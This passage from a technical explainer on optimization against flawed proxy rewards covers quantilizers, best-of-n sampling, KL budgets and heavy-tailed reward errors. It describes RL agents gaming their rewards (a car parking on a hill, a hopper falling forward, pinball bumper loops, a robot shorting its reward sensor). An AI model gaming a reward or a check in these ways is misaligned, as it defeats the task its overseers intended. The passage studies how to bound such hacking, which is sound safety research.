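With b = 0, the first row is Taylor's result. In the second row, no hidden loss exceeds b, so an optimizer can lose at most b and may as well take the highest score. A quantilizer could also lose b on everything it keeps, because large hidden benefits in the outputs it drops could offset that loss and leave the demonstrations looking adequate on average. Its guarantee is then its expected score minus b, which is no better than the optimizer's.

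If the hidden reward is unbounded, any departure from the demonstrations can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose the demonstrator gives two answers equally often, one with a hidden reward of a million and the other with a hidden reward of minus a million. The demonstrator's average hidden reward is zero. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 always returns the answer with the higher proxy score, and if that is the bad answer, its hidden reward is minus a million every time.

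Even moderate hidden benefits weaken the guarantee considerably. In the three-answer example, the proxy underrates the good answer A by 0.28 and the base model's answers by 0.19 on average. If the designers knew only these two numbers and the proxy scores, they could guarantee a true quality of at least 0.74 by sampling from the base model, 0.72 with q = 0.5 and 0.02 with q = 0.1. The actual values are 0.74, 0.88 and 0.80. Someone who relied on the guarantee alone would not optimize at all and would miss most of the available improvement.

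Which row of the table applies depends on the task. Carey concludes that quantilization offers a useful guarantee only if the implicit reward has an upper limit. Such a limit is plausible when the score captures most of a task's value and the main danger is damage elsewhere. It is less plausible for advice whose value lies in things an evaluator overlooks, such as a dull but important warning that selection by score would remove.

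### One decision at a time

Taylor's proof also treats the system as making a single decision. The ratios multiply over repeated decisions, as they do over the tokens of a long answer. Six choices with q = 0.1 can therefore make a particular plan a million times as likely as under the base model. Quantilizing once over whole plans keeps the cap at 10 but requires the system to evaluate complete plans in advance.

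### Why a log-probability bonus is not enough

Giving each output a bonus for being likely under the base model does not usefully cap the likelihood ratio for long texts. A policy that maximizes the total, U(y) + λ ln p0(y), returns the same output every time unless there is a tie, so that output's likelihood ratio is 1/p0(y). If the base model samples uniformly from a million outputs, they all get the same bonus, and the policy returns the one with the highest proxy score. If that output carries all the hidden cost, the expected cost is a million times the base model's.

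Carey notes that when actions are continuous, such as the force on a robot's joint, any exact value has a base probability of zero, so a policy that always picks one value has no lower limit on its performance. He found that the published methods for combining imitation with reinforcement learning all used a weighted sum of the two objectives. These methods were not designed to address errors in the reward, and he concludes that using them to do so could lead to arbitrarily severe losses.

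The bonus can still work well when there are few possible answers. In the three-answer example, the policy always returns the good answer when λ is above about 0.006 and always returns the hack when λ is lower. No value of λ produces a mixture. A KL penalty does produce one, because KL divergence also includes the average log-probability under the new policy, which penalizes the policy for concentrating on one output. Without this term, the bonus only rewards individual outputs and doesn't constrain the policy as a whole.

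### Carey's tests

Carey compared quantilizers, imitation and ordinary reinforcement learning in three simulated tasks with a deliberately flawed reward.

| Task | Reward given to the agent | True performance | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right at each step | Reaching the finish quickly | 901 |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | Average forward lean at the ankle | Staying up and moving forward | 3,835 |
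| Video Pinball | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

Carey's quantilizers were neural networks trained to copy only the top fraction q of demonstrations, ranked by the flawed reward, with q between 0.5 and 0.01. The imitation agent copied all the demonstrations. The reinforcement learners gamed the reward in every task. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the hopper leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent kept the ball bouncing between the bumpers.

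The quantilizers had better true performance than the reinforcement learners in all three tasks, but they rarely beat imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than imitation, while those with a larger q were not substantially better than imitation. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines is accurate for reinforcement learning but not for imitation.

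These results don't follow the theory closely. Only Video Pinball meets Taylor's condition, since its hidden part is always a penalty, yet quantilization did best in Hopper, where the condition fails. It succeeded there because people who leaned further forward also tended to hop better, so copying the runs with the most lean meant copying better runs. The quantilizers also learned from a finite set of demonstrations, and the top 1 percent of 380 pinball games is only about four games to learn from. In addition, a trained network only approximates the behaviour it copies.

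### A corrupted reward

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent that moves between states and sees a reward in each. In some states, called corrupt, the reward it sees differs from the true one. In the paper's example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The paper proves that without any assumption about the corruption, every agent's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

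Their positive result assumes that few states are corrupt, that states with high true reward are common, and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. The quantilising agent explores every state, randomly picks one with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. This is the score-threshold design, with all states equally likely in the base distribution.

Let r be the share of corrupt states. The assumption about common rewards means that at least a share 1 − δ of the states pass the threshold δ. In the worst case, all the corrupt states pass and have a true reward of zero, so the agent lands on one with probability at most r/(1 − δ). Otherwise it gets at least δ. A threshold of 1 − √r gives the highest guaranteed average true reward, (1 − √r)². If 0.1 percent of the states are corrupt, this average is at most about 0.06 below the maximum reward of 1. The chance of landing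 in a corrupt state rises from 0.1 percent to at most 3.2 percent, so the likelihood ratio is about 32.

Under the same assumptions, an agent that maximizes observed reward can lose nearly all the true reward, and so can a Bayesian agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward. Once the Bayesian agent has seen every state, it settles on the observed value that it considers the best sign of high true reward, and a corrupt state may show that value.

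Not every kind of randomness gives this protection. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent with many actions, one of which leads to a good state with an observed reward just below 1. All the others lead to a corrupt state whose observed reward is 1 and true reward is 0. Standard methods that randomize over actions spend almost all their time in the corrupt state, because nearly every action leads there. The quantilizing agent randomizes over the two states instead, so it is in the good one half the time. The result therefore depends on whether the base distribution is over states or actions, since the hack makes up half of the states but nearly all of the actions.

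They tested the agent on a grid of about 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. Q-learning is a standard reinforcement learning method, and softmax Q-learning is a more random version of it. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs.

| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
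|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Q-learning had an average observed reward of 0.92 in all three settings, about as high as the quantilising agent's, but almost no true reward. All three thresholds admit the same tiles, the goals and the corrupt one. Choosing evenly among these would give true rewards of 0.45, 0.60 and 0.72 with one, two and four goal tiles. The results are close to this with two and four goal tiles but lower with one. At δ = 0.8 with one goal tile, the quantilising agent was nearly always on the corrupt tile, so the program evidently did not choose evenly there.

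Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 0.32 to 0.45 for two and four goal tiles, because an agent that settles on the corrupt tile gets almost no true reward for the rest of the run. The grid also suited the method, since the agent could visit every tile and stay on the one it chose. Everitt and colleagues define a more general agent for environments where this is impossible, but it has to evaluate every fixed policy, and they describe it as unsuitable for practical use.

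## Best-of-n sampling and its KL bound

Best-of-n sampling limits expected hidden cost in the same way as a quantilizer with q = 1/n, even though it always returns the candidate with the highest proxy score. The limit follows from the probability of returning each output, which Beirami and colleagues calculate by treating each draw from the base model as a random number between 0 and 1.

Arrange all possible outputs along the interval from 0 to 1 in order of proxy score, and give each a segment as long as its base probability. A random point on the interval then lands in each segment as often as the base model writes that output. Best-of-n picks n random points and returns the output whose segment contains the rightmost one. All n points lie at or below a position t with probability tⁿ. An output whose segment runs from a to b therefore has probability

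p(y) = bⁿ − aⁿ

In the three-answer example, B has the lowest proxy score, so its segment runs from 0 to 0.49. A's runs from 0.49 to 0.98, and the hack C's from 0.98 to 1. Best-of-4 sampling returns B with probability 0.49⁴, or 6 percent, C with probability 1 − 0.98⁴, or 8 percent, and A the other 86 percent of the time. If several outputs have the same score, the formula gives their combined probability, and random tie-breaking divides it among them in proportion to their base probabilities.

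When every output has a very short segment, best-of-n makes an output at position u about nuⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as it was under the base model. This weight depends only on the ranking and rises steeply towards the top. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that with 64 draws, about half of best-of-n's outputs come from the top 1 percent of the base distribution.

### The cap, and the difference from a quantilizer

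The weight nuⁿ⁻¹ is never more than n, so no output becomes more than n times as likely as under the base model. The same cap holds for outputs with long segments, because best-of-n can return an output y only if y is among the n draws, which has probability at most n × p0(y). As with quantilizers, if the hidden cost is never negative, its expected value is at most n times the base model's.

A quantilizer that works from n samples is the same as best-of-n when q = 1/n. But an exact quantilizer with the same q returns only outputs in the top 1/n and multiplies the probability of each by n. Best-of-n sometimes returns outputs from below the top 1/n, and within the top 1/n it is more likely to return those with the highest scores.

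The table compares the two for a base model with many outputs, each unlikely. The win rate is how often the policy's output has a higher proxy score than a single draw from the base model.

| | Best-of-10 | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest likelihood ratio | 10 | 10 |
| Share of outputs from the top tenth | 65% | 100% |
| Win rate | 91% | 95% |
| KL (nats) | 1.40 | 2.30 |
| Chi-squared | 4.3 | 9 |

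Best-of-n's win rate against the base model is at most n/(n + 1). Suppose we draw n + 1 outputs from the base model, give n of them to best-of-n and keep one as its opponent. If there are no ties, each output is equally likely to have the highest score, so best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1). Ties lower the rate, because Beirami and colleagues count a tie as half a win.

The quantilizer has a higher win rate than best-of-n for the same cap, as its optimality theorem implies, but a lower one for the same KL divergence. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-N Sampling* (2024) shows that best-of-n has essentially the best possible trade-off between win rate and KL. But comparing the methods at equal KL leaves out the worst case. A quantilizer with the same KL as best-of-10 has a q of about 0.25 and a win rate of 88 percent, and it makes no output more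 than 4.1 times as likely. Its win rate is three points lower than best-of-10's, but the largest possible increase in hidden cost is less than half as large.

Beirami and colleagues also analyse rewind-and-repeat, which draws outputs one at a time until one reaches a chosen proxy score. It behaves like a quantilizer whose q is the base probability of reaching that score, and it needs 1/q draws on average. With an average of ten draws, its win rate is 95 percent, compared with 91 percent for best-of-10. But like any design with a score threshold, it has no fixed cap. If only one output in a million reaches the required score, the average number of draws and the cap are both a million.

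Developers can at least notice this from the number of draws. If the procedure stops at draw M, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence. For example, if it accepts the fifth draw, the estimate is 2.1 nats.

### The KL formula is only an upper bound

With the weight nuⁿ⁻¹ as the likelihood ratio, the KL divergence is ln n plus n − 1 times the average of ln u. The average of ln u under best-of-n is −1/n, which gives

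KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For large n, this is about one nat less than the quantilizer's ln n.

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) gives this formula as exact when no single output has a positive probability. Language models do not meet that condition, but several papers used the formula as an equality. Gao and colleagues, for example, used n alone to calculate the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling.

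Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is an upper bound. The formula treats every point on the interval as a separate output, but a real output covers a segment. Within a segment from a to b, the weight nuⁿ⁻¹ varies, and the output's likelihood ratio is the average weight, (bⁿ − aⁿ)/(b − a). The function x ln x curves upwards, so its value at the average weight is at most its average value over the segment. Each output therefore contributes no more to the true KL divergence than its segment contributes to the formula.

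Their simplest example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Best-of-n returns the worse output only if all n draws produce it, which happens with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The true KL divergence is ln 2 − h(2⁻ⁿ), where h(x) = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability x.

| Draws (n) | Chance of the worse output | True KL (nats) | Formula (nats) |
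|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 6% | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.69 | 1.40 |
| 100 | almost 0 | 0.69 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 0.69 | 5.91 |

The true KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.693, because a policy that always returns the better output is only twice as likely to return it as the base model. After ten draws, further sampling hardly changes the policy, but the formula's value keeps growing without limit. The win rate also stays below its bound, approaching 75 percent, because the base model produces the better output half the time and each resulting tie counts as half a win.

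The formula also overstates the KL divergence whenever the highest-scoring output has a noticeable base probability. In the three-answer example, the true KL divergence of best-of-n approaches ln 50, or 3.91 nats, as n grows and the hack is selected almost every time. The formula gives 5.91 nats for 1,000 draws.

The formula is nearly exact when the n draws are unlikely to contain the same output twice. Beirami and colleagues prove that the error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two independent draws coincide. If no output has a base probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, so the formula is accurate when n²δ is small. The first bound can be much tighter than the second. For example, if one output has a base probability of one in 1,000 and every other output has a negligible probability, two draws coincide about once in a million times. The first bound then limits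 the error for 100 draws to 0.02 nats, while the second limits it only to almost 20 nats.

This condition usually holds for long, varied answers but often fails for short factual ones. Beirami and colleagues tested the formula on Gemma 9B with prompts that included "What is the capital of France?" For that kind of prompt, the formula was already far from the true value at about 20 draws. Studies that plotted quality against the formula therefore overstated how far best-of-n had moved from the base model, which made it look worse than it is.

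### What the KL divergence misses about rare hacks

If the highest-scoring output is a hack that the base model produces with probability p, best-of-n returns it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, as in the three-answer example. A language model may have many versions of a hack, each with a tiny probability. The same formula applies if p is their combined probability and they all outscore every other output. The table uses a p of one in 10,000.

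| Draws (n) | Chance of returning the hack | Times likelier than under the base model | KL bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.2% | 16 | 1.84 |
| 100 | 1% | 99.5 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 952 | 5.91 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 6,321 | 8.21 |

The KL bound grows with the logarithm of n, while the chance of returning the hack grows almost in proportion to n until the hack becomes common. Increasing n from 100 to 1,000 raises the bound by 63 percent and the chance of a hack almost tenfold. Over a million answers, the base model would return the hack about 100 times and best-of-100 sampling about 10,000 times.

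*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) likewise notes that the logarithm in the KL bound still grows, though slowly, and that the chance of finding a rare exploit depends on its base probability and the number of draws. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) attributes the poor outputs of best-of-n at large n to reward-model errors in the tail of the base distribution.

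The true KL divergence can give even less warning than the bound. Beirami and colleagues give an example of a model with only five outputs. The highest-scoring output has a base probability of one in 10,000, and the other four are equally likely. Going from 100 draws to 1,000 raises the chance of returning the top output from 1 to 9.5 percent, but it raises the true KL divergence only from about 1.4 to 1.8 nats.

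The win rate is no better as a warning of reward hacking. Its upper bound rises by less than one percentage point between 100 and 10,000 draws, from 99.0 to 99.99 percent. A hacked output also counts as a win, because the comparison uses the proxy score.

To keep the risk of a top-scoring hack below a small level r, developers need to keep n below about r/p. If p is one in 10,000 and the acceptable risk is 1 percent, they could use about 100 draws. But p is usually unknown. If 3,000 samples contained no hacks, developers can conclude only that p is probably below one in 1,000, so the risk with 16 draws could be as high as 1.6 percent.

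This calculation depends on the hack having the highest score. Suppose instead that 1 percent of outputs are good and score higher than the hack, which still has a base probability of one in 10,000. With 100 draws, best-of-n returns the hack 0.37 percent of the time. With 1,000 draws, the sample almost always contains a better-scoring output, so the hack becomes about 24 times rarer than under the base model. A large enough n therefore suppresses a hack unless it has the highest score, in which case more draws make it more likely.

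### Testing with fewer draws than the system uses

Developers can use a single pool of N outputs to estimate how best-of-n will perform for any n up to N, but no higher, if they know the true quality of each output. OpenAI describes an estimator that considers every possible subset of n outputs in the pool, which is more accurate than running best-of-n repeatedly.

Gui and colleagues prove that a flaw affecting only the top share δ of the ranking changes expected true quality by at most nδ times the full range of quality. If the flaw affects the top one in 10,000 outputs, its effect in a test with 32 draws is at most 0.3 percent of that range. With 10,000 draws, the loss could reach 63 percent. They conclude that developers should never extrapolate a rising quality curve beyond the size of the pool.

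*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states that, as n grows, any bounded measure of true quality either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. A simple counterexample shows that this is too general. If it held for every such measure, extrapolation would be safer, because a curve that has started to fall would keep falling.

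| Position in the proxy ranking | True quality |
|---|---|
| Lowest 50% | 0 |
| Next 49% | 1 |
| Next 0.99% | 0 |
| Top 0.01% | 1 |

Expected quality is 0.49 with one draw, 0.92 with five, 0.10 with 1,000 and almost 1 with 100,000, so it rises, falls and rises again. The theorem of Gui and colleagues allows this, because it guarantees only that the best-of-n curve has no more turns than the curve of true quality along the proxy ranking. It guarantees a single peak when true quality rises and then falls along that ranking. To rely on that guarantee, developers would have to know that this pattern holds even for outputs too rare to appear in their tests.

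### Selecting block by block

Best-of-n can also choose among pieces of an answer. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version that draws K continuations of a fixed number of tokens, keeps the one with the highest score and continues from there. The scorer must predict the finished answer's score from unfinished text. In the paper's experiments, this version reached the same reward as ordinary best-of-K while using a K up to ten times smaller. It also lets a system show the start of an answer before generating the rest.

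The gain comes from combining choices. With four candidates in each of 15 blocks, the system chooses from only 60 pieces, but its choices together can favour one text out of a vast number of possible combinations. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses a simple case in which the total score is the sum of the scores of independent symbols. To score well above average, selecting among whole sequences needs a number of draws that grows exponentially with length, while selecting one symbol at a time does not.

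As with repeated quantilization, the caps for each block multiply, so an answer of m blocks can become up to Kᵐ times as likely. The KL bound grows only in proportion to the number of blocks. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is the average number of blocks times (ln K − (K − 1)/K).

*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports this bound for a method that selects among blocks of 16 tokens. The paper's figures correspond to about 15 blocks per answer, which gives the ratio caps in the last column.

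| Candidates (K) | KL bound, whole answers | Ratio cap, whole answers | KL bound, blocks | Ratio cap, 15 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 2 | 2.9 | 3 × 10⁴ |
| 4 | 0.64 | 4 | 9.4 | 10⁹ |
| 8 | 1.20 | 8 | 18.1 | 4 × 10¹³ |
| 16 | 1.84 | 16 | 27.7 | 10¹⁸ |

These are upper limits, and a real scorer may not push every block in the same direction. When it does, a hack that takes several steps can become much more likely. Suppose a hack takes six steps, each in its own block, and the base model takes each step with probability 0.1 if it has taken the earlier ones. The base model then completes the hack with probability one in a million, and best-of-4 over whole answers returns it at most four times in a million. If the scorer favours every step, blockwise best-of-4 takes each one with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 percent, and completes the hack about once in 600 answers, although both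 methods generate the same amount of text.

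## What a KL budget permits

Most preference training limits the KL divergence from the base model and sets no limit on individual likelihood ratios. It looks for the policy p that maximizes

E_p[U] − λ × KL(p ‖ p0)

where U is the proxy score and λ is the price of each nat of divergence. The solution is the exponential rule from the three-answer example:

p*(y) = p0(y) × exp(U(y)/λ) / Z

The rescaling factor Z is the average of exp(U/λ) under the base model. Taking logarithms gives U(y) = λ ln(p*(y)/p0(y)) + λ ln Z. Substituting this into the objective gives λ ln Z − λ × KL(p ‖ p*). The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only when p equals p*.

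A fixed KL budget leads to the same policies, because lowering λ gives the highest possible proxy score at each budget. Unlike best-of-n, the rule depends on how far apart the scores are. In the three-answer example, where the hack C scores only 0.02 more than the good answer A, the results are as follows.

| λ | KL (nats) | Chance of returning C | Expected proxy score | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
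| Base model | 0 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 4% | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 0.47 | 5% | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| 0.02 | 0.70 | 10% | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 23% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 2.30 | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |

True quality peaks at about 0.6 nats. A developer who chose a budget of 2.3 nats would end up well below the base model.

### How far the score can rise

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive the exact gain in proxy score from the logarithmic form of the solution. They average it once over the outputs of p* and once over those of the base model, then subtract. The term λ ln Z cancels, which leaves

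gain = λ × [KL(p* ‖ p0) + KL(p0 ‖ p*)]

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence, which adds the KL divergences in both directions. In the three-answer example with λ = 0.05, the two parts are 0.47 and 0.77 nats. The gain is therefore 0.05 × 1.23, or about 0.06, as the table shows.

Earlier work had only an upper bound on the gain. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows that the gain grows no faster than the square root of the KL divergence if the score's tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. For a normally distributed score, the Jeffreys formula gives a gain of exactly √(2 × KL) standard deviations.

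Monteiro Paes and colleagues also show that the change in any other quantity, such as true quality, equals its covariance with the likelihood ratio p*(y)/p0(y) under the base model. When λ is large, this ratio rises almost linearly with the proxy score. A bounded proxy that correlates positively with true quality under the base model will therefore improve quality if the training is light enough. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) similarly concludes that, however little information a proxy carries about the true reward, some proxy beats the baseline under a tight enough limit of this kind.

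As λ shrinks, the ratio becomes large for the few highest-scoring outputs and close to zero for the rest, so the ordinary correlation between proxy and quality is a poor predictor of the result. The exponential also magnifies errors in the score. If the proxy overrates an output by 0.1, the output's weight is too high by a factor of 7.4 at λ = 0.05 and 22,000 at λ = 0.01.

Averaging several reward models shrinks their independent errors but not the errors they share. This limitation matters because developers often fine-tune all the models from the same base model.

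The covariance formula needs only samples from the base model, so developers can estimate the best possible trade-off between score and KL before any training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did this for a summarization task and a safety task. Best-of-n with up to 10,000 draws came close to the best trade-off, while three common training methods (PPO, GRPO and DPO) fell well short of it. But the comparison measures only how efficiently each method raises the score. The estimates also use at most 10,000 samples per prompt, which would usually miss a one-in-a-million hack.

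### Equal KL, unequal risk

Best-of-1,000 has a KL bound of 5.91 nats. A trained policy with the same KL divergence can be far more dangerous. Suppose that the base model produces a hack with probability p. The cheapest way to raise this to x, in KL terms, is to scale down all other outputs by the same factor. The cost is

x ln(x/p) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − p))

The table shows how common a policy can make the hack for 5.91 nats.

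| Base probability of the hack | Highest share with 5.91 nats | Highest share with best-of-1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 63% |
| 1 in a million | 48% | 0.1% |
| 1 in a billion | 32% | 0.0001% |
| 1 in a trillion | 23% | 0.0000001% |

If the hack's probability under the base model falls from one in a million to one in a trillion, its highest possible share under best-of-1,000 also falls by a factor of a million. Under the KL budget, that maximum only halves, because KL depends on the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The calculation is the same for any base model, including one that imitates a trusted person.

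These are the worst policies that the budget permits, and training will not necessarily find them. Training favours a rare hack only if the hack scores high enough. Suppose that ordinary scores follow a bell curve and a one-in-a-million hack scores six standard deviations above the average. The policy with the highest expected score within a budget of 5.91 nats then returns the hack about 26 percent of the time. The hack's score doesn't need to be absurdly high, since the top one in a million ordinary outputs score at least 4.8 standard deviations above the average.

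### When errors have heavy tails

If the proxy can overrate outputs without limit, even a tiny KL budget may allow enormous errors. Suppose the error X follows a Pareto distribution in which X is at least 1 and exceeds any larger value t with probability 1/t². The mean error is then 2, and the mean of the errors above t is 2t.

Errors above one million occur once in a trillion draws and average two million. A policy that moves 0.00005 of its probability to them raises the mean error by 0.00005 × 2,000,000, or 100, with a KL divergence of less than 0.001 nats from the base model. Moving probability further into the tail produces the same increase with even less divergence.

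| Error threshold | Probability moved above it | Increase in mean error | KL (nats) | Largest likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 100 | 0.49 | 50,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 100 | 0.06 | 500,000 |
| 1 million | 0.00005 | 100 | 0.0008 | 50 million |
| 1 billion | 0.00000005 | 100 | 0.000001 | 50 billion |

The chi-squared divergence, by contrast, is about 2,500 in every row.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this happens with every heavy-tailed distribution. In the paper, the proxy score is U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the error.

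| Theorem | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A quantity is heavy-tailed under the base distribution | Its mean can be arbitrarily high at an arbitrarily small KL |
| 2 | The quantity is light-tailed | A KL budget limits its mean, and the shift in the mean vanishes as the KL does |
| 3 | A language model's proxy score is heavy-tailed | Theorem 1 also holds for policies that write one token at a time |
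| 4 | V and X are light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit | With a KL penalty, the best policy's true quality grows without limit as λ falls to zero |
| 5 | X is heavy-tailed, V has a much lighter tail, and they are independent | Selecting outputs above an ever higher score returns true quality to the base average |
| 6 | The tail of X is thinner than any exponential, V has no upper limit, and they are independent | The same selection raises true quality without limit |

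The proof of Theorem 1 generalizes the Pareto example. The policy raises the probability of values above t to c/t, for a constant c. These values contribute at least c to the mean, because each exceeds t. The KL cost is at most about c/t times the negative logarithm of their base probability. For a heavy tail, this logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the cost goes to zero as t increases. Since c can be arbitrarily large, the mean can be too.

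A short argument for Theorem 2 uses the penalized objective with V in place of the proxy score. The maximum of this objective is λ ln Z, so a policy's mean V can be at most λ × KL + λ ln Z. If V is light-tailed, Z is finite for a large enough λ, and so is this bound. If V is heavy-tailed, Z is infinite for every λ, and the penalized objective has no maximum.

Theorem 3 uses the fact that a language model generates text one token at a time and that the score depends only on the finished text. Kwa and colleagues first choose how much to raise the probability of each complete text, using only its score, and then work out the next-token probabilities that produce this distribution.

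Together, the first three theorems establish a result called catastrophic Goodhart. If true quality is light-tailed and the proxy score is heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model, but are no better than it. Such a policy behaves almost exactly like the base model but occasionally returns an output with an extreme proxy score.

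"Catastrophic" here means that optimization achieves nothing. By Theorem 2, average quality stays close to the base model's. But if the harm from rare outputs is heavy-tailed, a KL budget doesn't limit the average harm. In a reply under *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum version of the work, one of the researchers explains that if quality and error are both heavy-tailed, either could take almost any value at an arbitrarily low KL.

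### The independence assumption

The encouraging results, Theorems 4 and 6, require error to be independent of quality. Since U = V + X, the weight exp(U/λ) in Theorem 4 equals exp(V/λ) × exp(X/λ). If error is independent of quality, exp(X/λ) has the same average at every level of quality. Training then favours high-quality outputs as strongly as it would if the proxy had no error, though it also favours high errors.

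Theorems 5 and 6 concern selecting outputs that score above a threshold. When the error is heavy-tailed, a very high score almost always comes from a huge error. An error of a million is about as likely as an error of a million minus three, so the score carries almost no information about whether quality was 0 or 3. With a very thin tail, each extra point of error is much less likely than the last. A higher-quality output needs less error to reach the threshold, so high quality becomes the more likely explanation.

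Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence seems to fail in practice and that the obvious weaker assumptions are not enough. In their counterexample, true quality follows a standard normal distribution. Outputs with quality between −1 and 1 get a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2, and all others are scored exactly. The error averages zero at every level of quality and has a light tail. But the highest scores come mostly from the middling outputs, because their errors spread more widely than quality does, so expected quality levels off. The paper gives its limit as 0, but it is actually 1, because the best of the middling outputs need the least error to reach a high score.

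Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-n can do worse than choosing at random if the proxy's errors vary most on low-quality outputs, even when every error is normally distributed. Bad outputs then get both the lowest and the highest scores. In one of their simulations, quality fell with more draws even though the proxy ranked about 83 percent of pairs correctly.

Dependence between quality and error is not always harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) show in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* that if quality and error are jointly normal and quality varies more than error, selecting for the proxy raises quality without limit, however the two are correlated. Quality's larger variance ensures that it correlates positively with the proxy, and for jointly normal quantities a positive correlation is enough for selection to keep raising quality. In another of their examples, error follows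 a power law and is largest when quality is lowest, so selecting for the proxy drives quality to its minimum.

Gao and colleagues saw quality fall during optimization, even though the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appear light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think quality probably fell because a reward model's error is not independent of true quality. Outputs with large errors may have features that the reward model scores highly and people dislike.

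### What a ratio cap still guarantees

A cap on the likelihood ratio limits the mean of any error whose mean is finite under the base model, even if the error has a heavy tail. Under a cap of 1,000, the mean error is highest when the policy samples only from the thousandth of the base distribution with the largest errors. In the Pareto example, those errors start at about 32 and average about 63. A quantilizer with q = 1/1,000 that ranked outputs by error would reach that average with a KL divergence of 6.9 nats, more than 8,000 times that of the policy that raised the mean error by 100 with values above one million. The cap forbids that policy because it makes some outputs 50 million times as likely as the base model does.

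The cap has to stay fixed, because lowering q raises the error a quantilizer can allow. In the Pareto example, its highest possible mean error is 2/√q, which is 2,000 when q is one in a million and grows without limit as q approaches zero. In that limit, if error and quality are independent, true quality returns to the base model's average (Theorem 5). A moderate q can still improve quality, since the selected scores are not so extreme that only huge errors can explain them. According to the forum version, capping the ratio, as quantilizers do, still gives positive utility under heavy tails.

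Kwa and colleagues simulated this with best-of-n. True quality and error were independent, and quality had a standard deviation of 2. With normal errors, quality rose steadily up to 65,536 draws. They also paired each of three heavy-tailed error distributions, all with a standard deviation of 1, with two distributions of quality. In five of the six pairings, quality rose at first and began to fall at around 100 to 1,000 draws. When errors came from a Lévy distribution, which has an infinite mean, quality didn't improve significantly. A ratio cap can't limit the mean of such an error, because even the base model's mean error is infinite.

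When true quality has an upper limit, Gui and colleagues identify a case between light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors. If the errors are independent and normal, best-of-n approaches the highest possible quality as n grows. If the error tails fall exponentially, quality levels off above the base average but below the maximum. If the tails are heavier, quality eventually returns to the base average.

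Other divergences can also limit heavy-tailed errors. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study tails that are heavier than exponential but thinner than a Pareto tail. In one of their examples, a rule takes the highest of n scores with probability c/ln n and otherwise picks one at random. If c = 1 and each score exceeds x with probability exp(−√x), the selected score has a mean of about 17 with a KL divergence of 0.74 nats when n is a million, and about 31 with 0.84 nats when n is a trillion. The mean keeps growing as n increases, but the KL divergence never exceeds 1 nat.

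They prove that the gain in proxy score stays finite for such tails under a budget on any Rényi divergence of order greater than one (KL has order one). The same result covers best-of-n with a fixed number of draws.

### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

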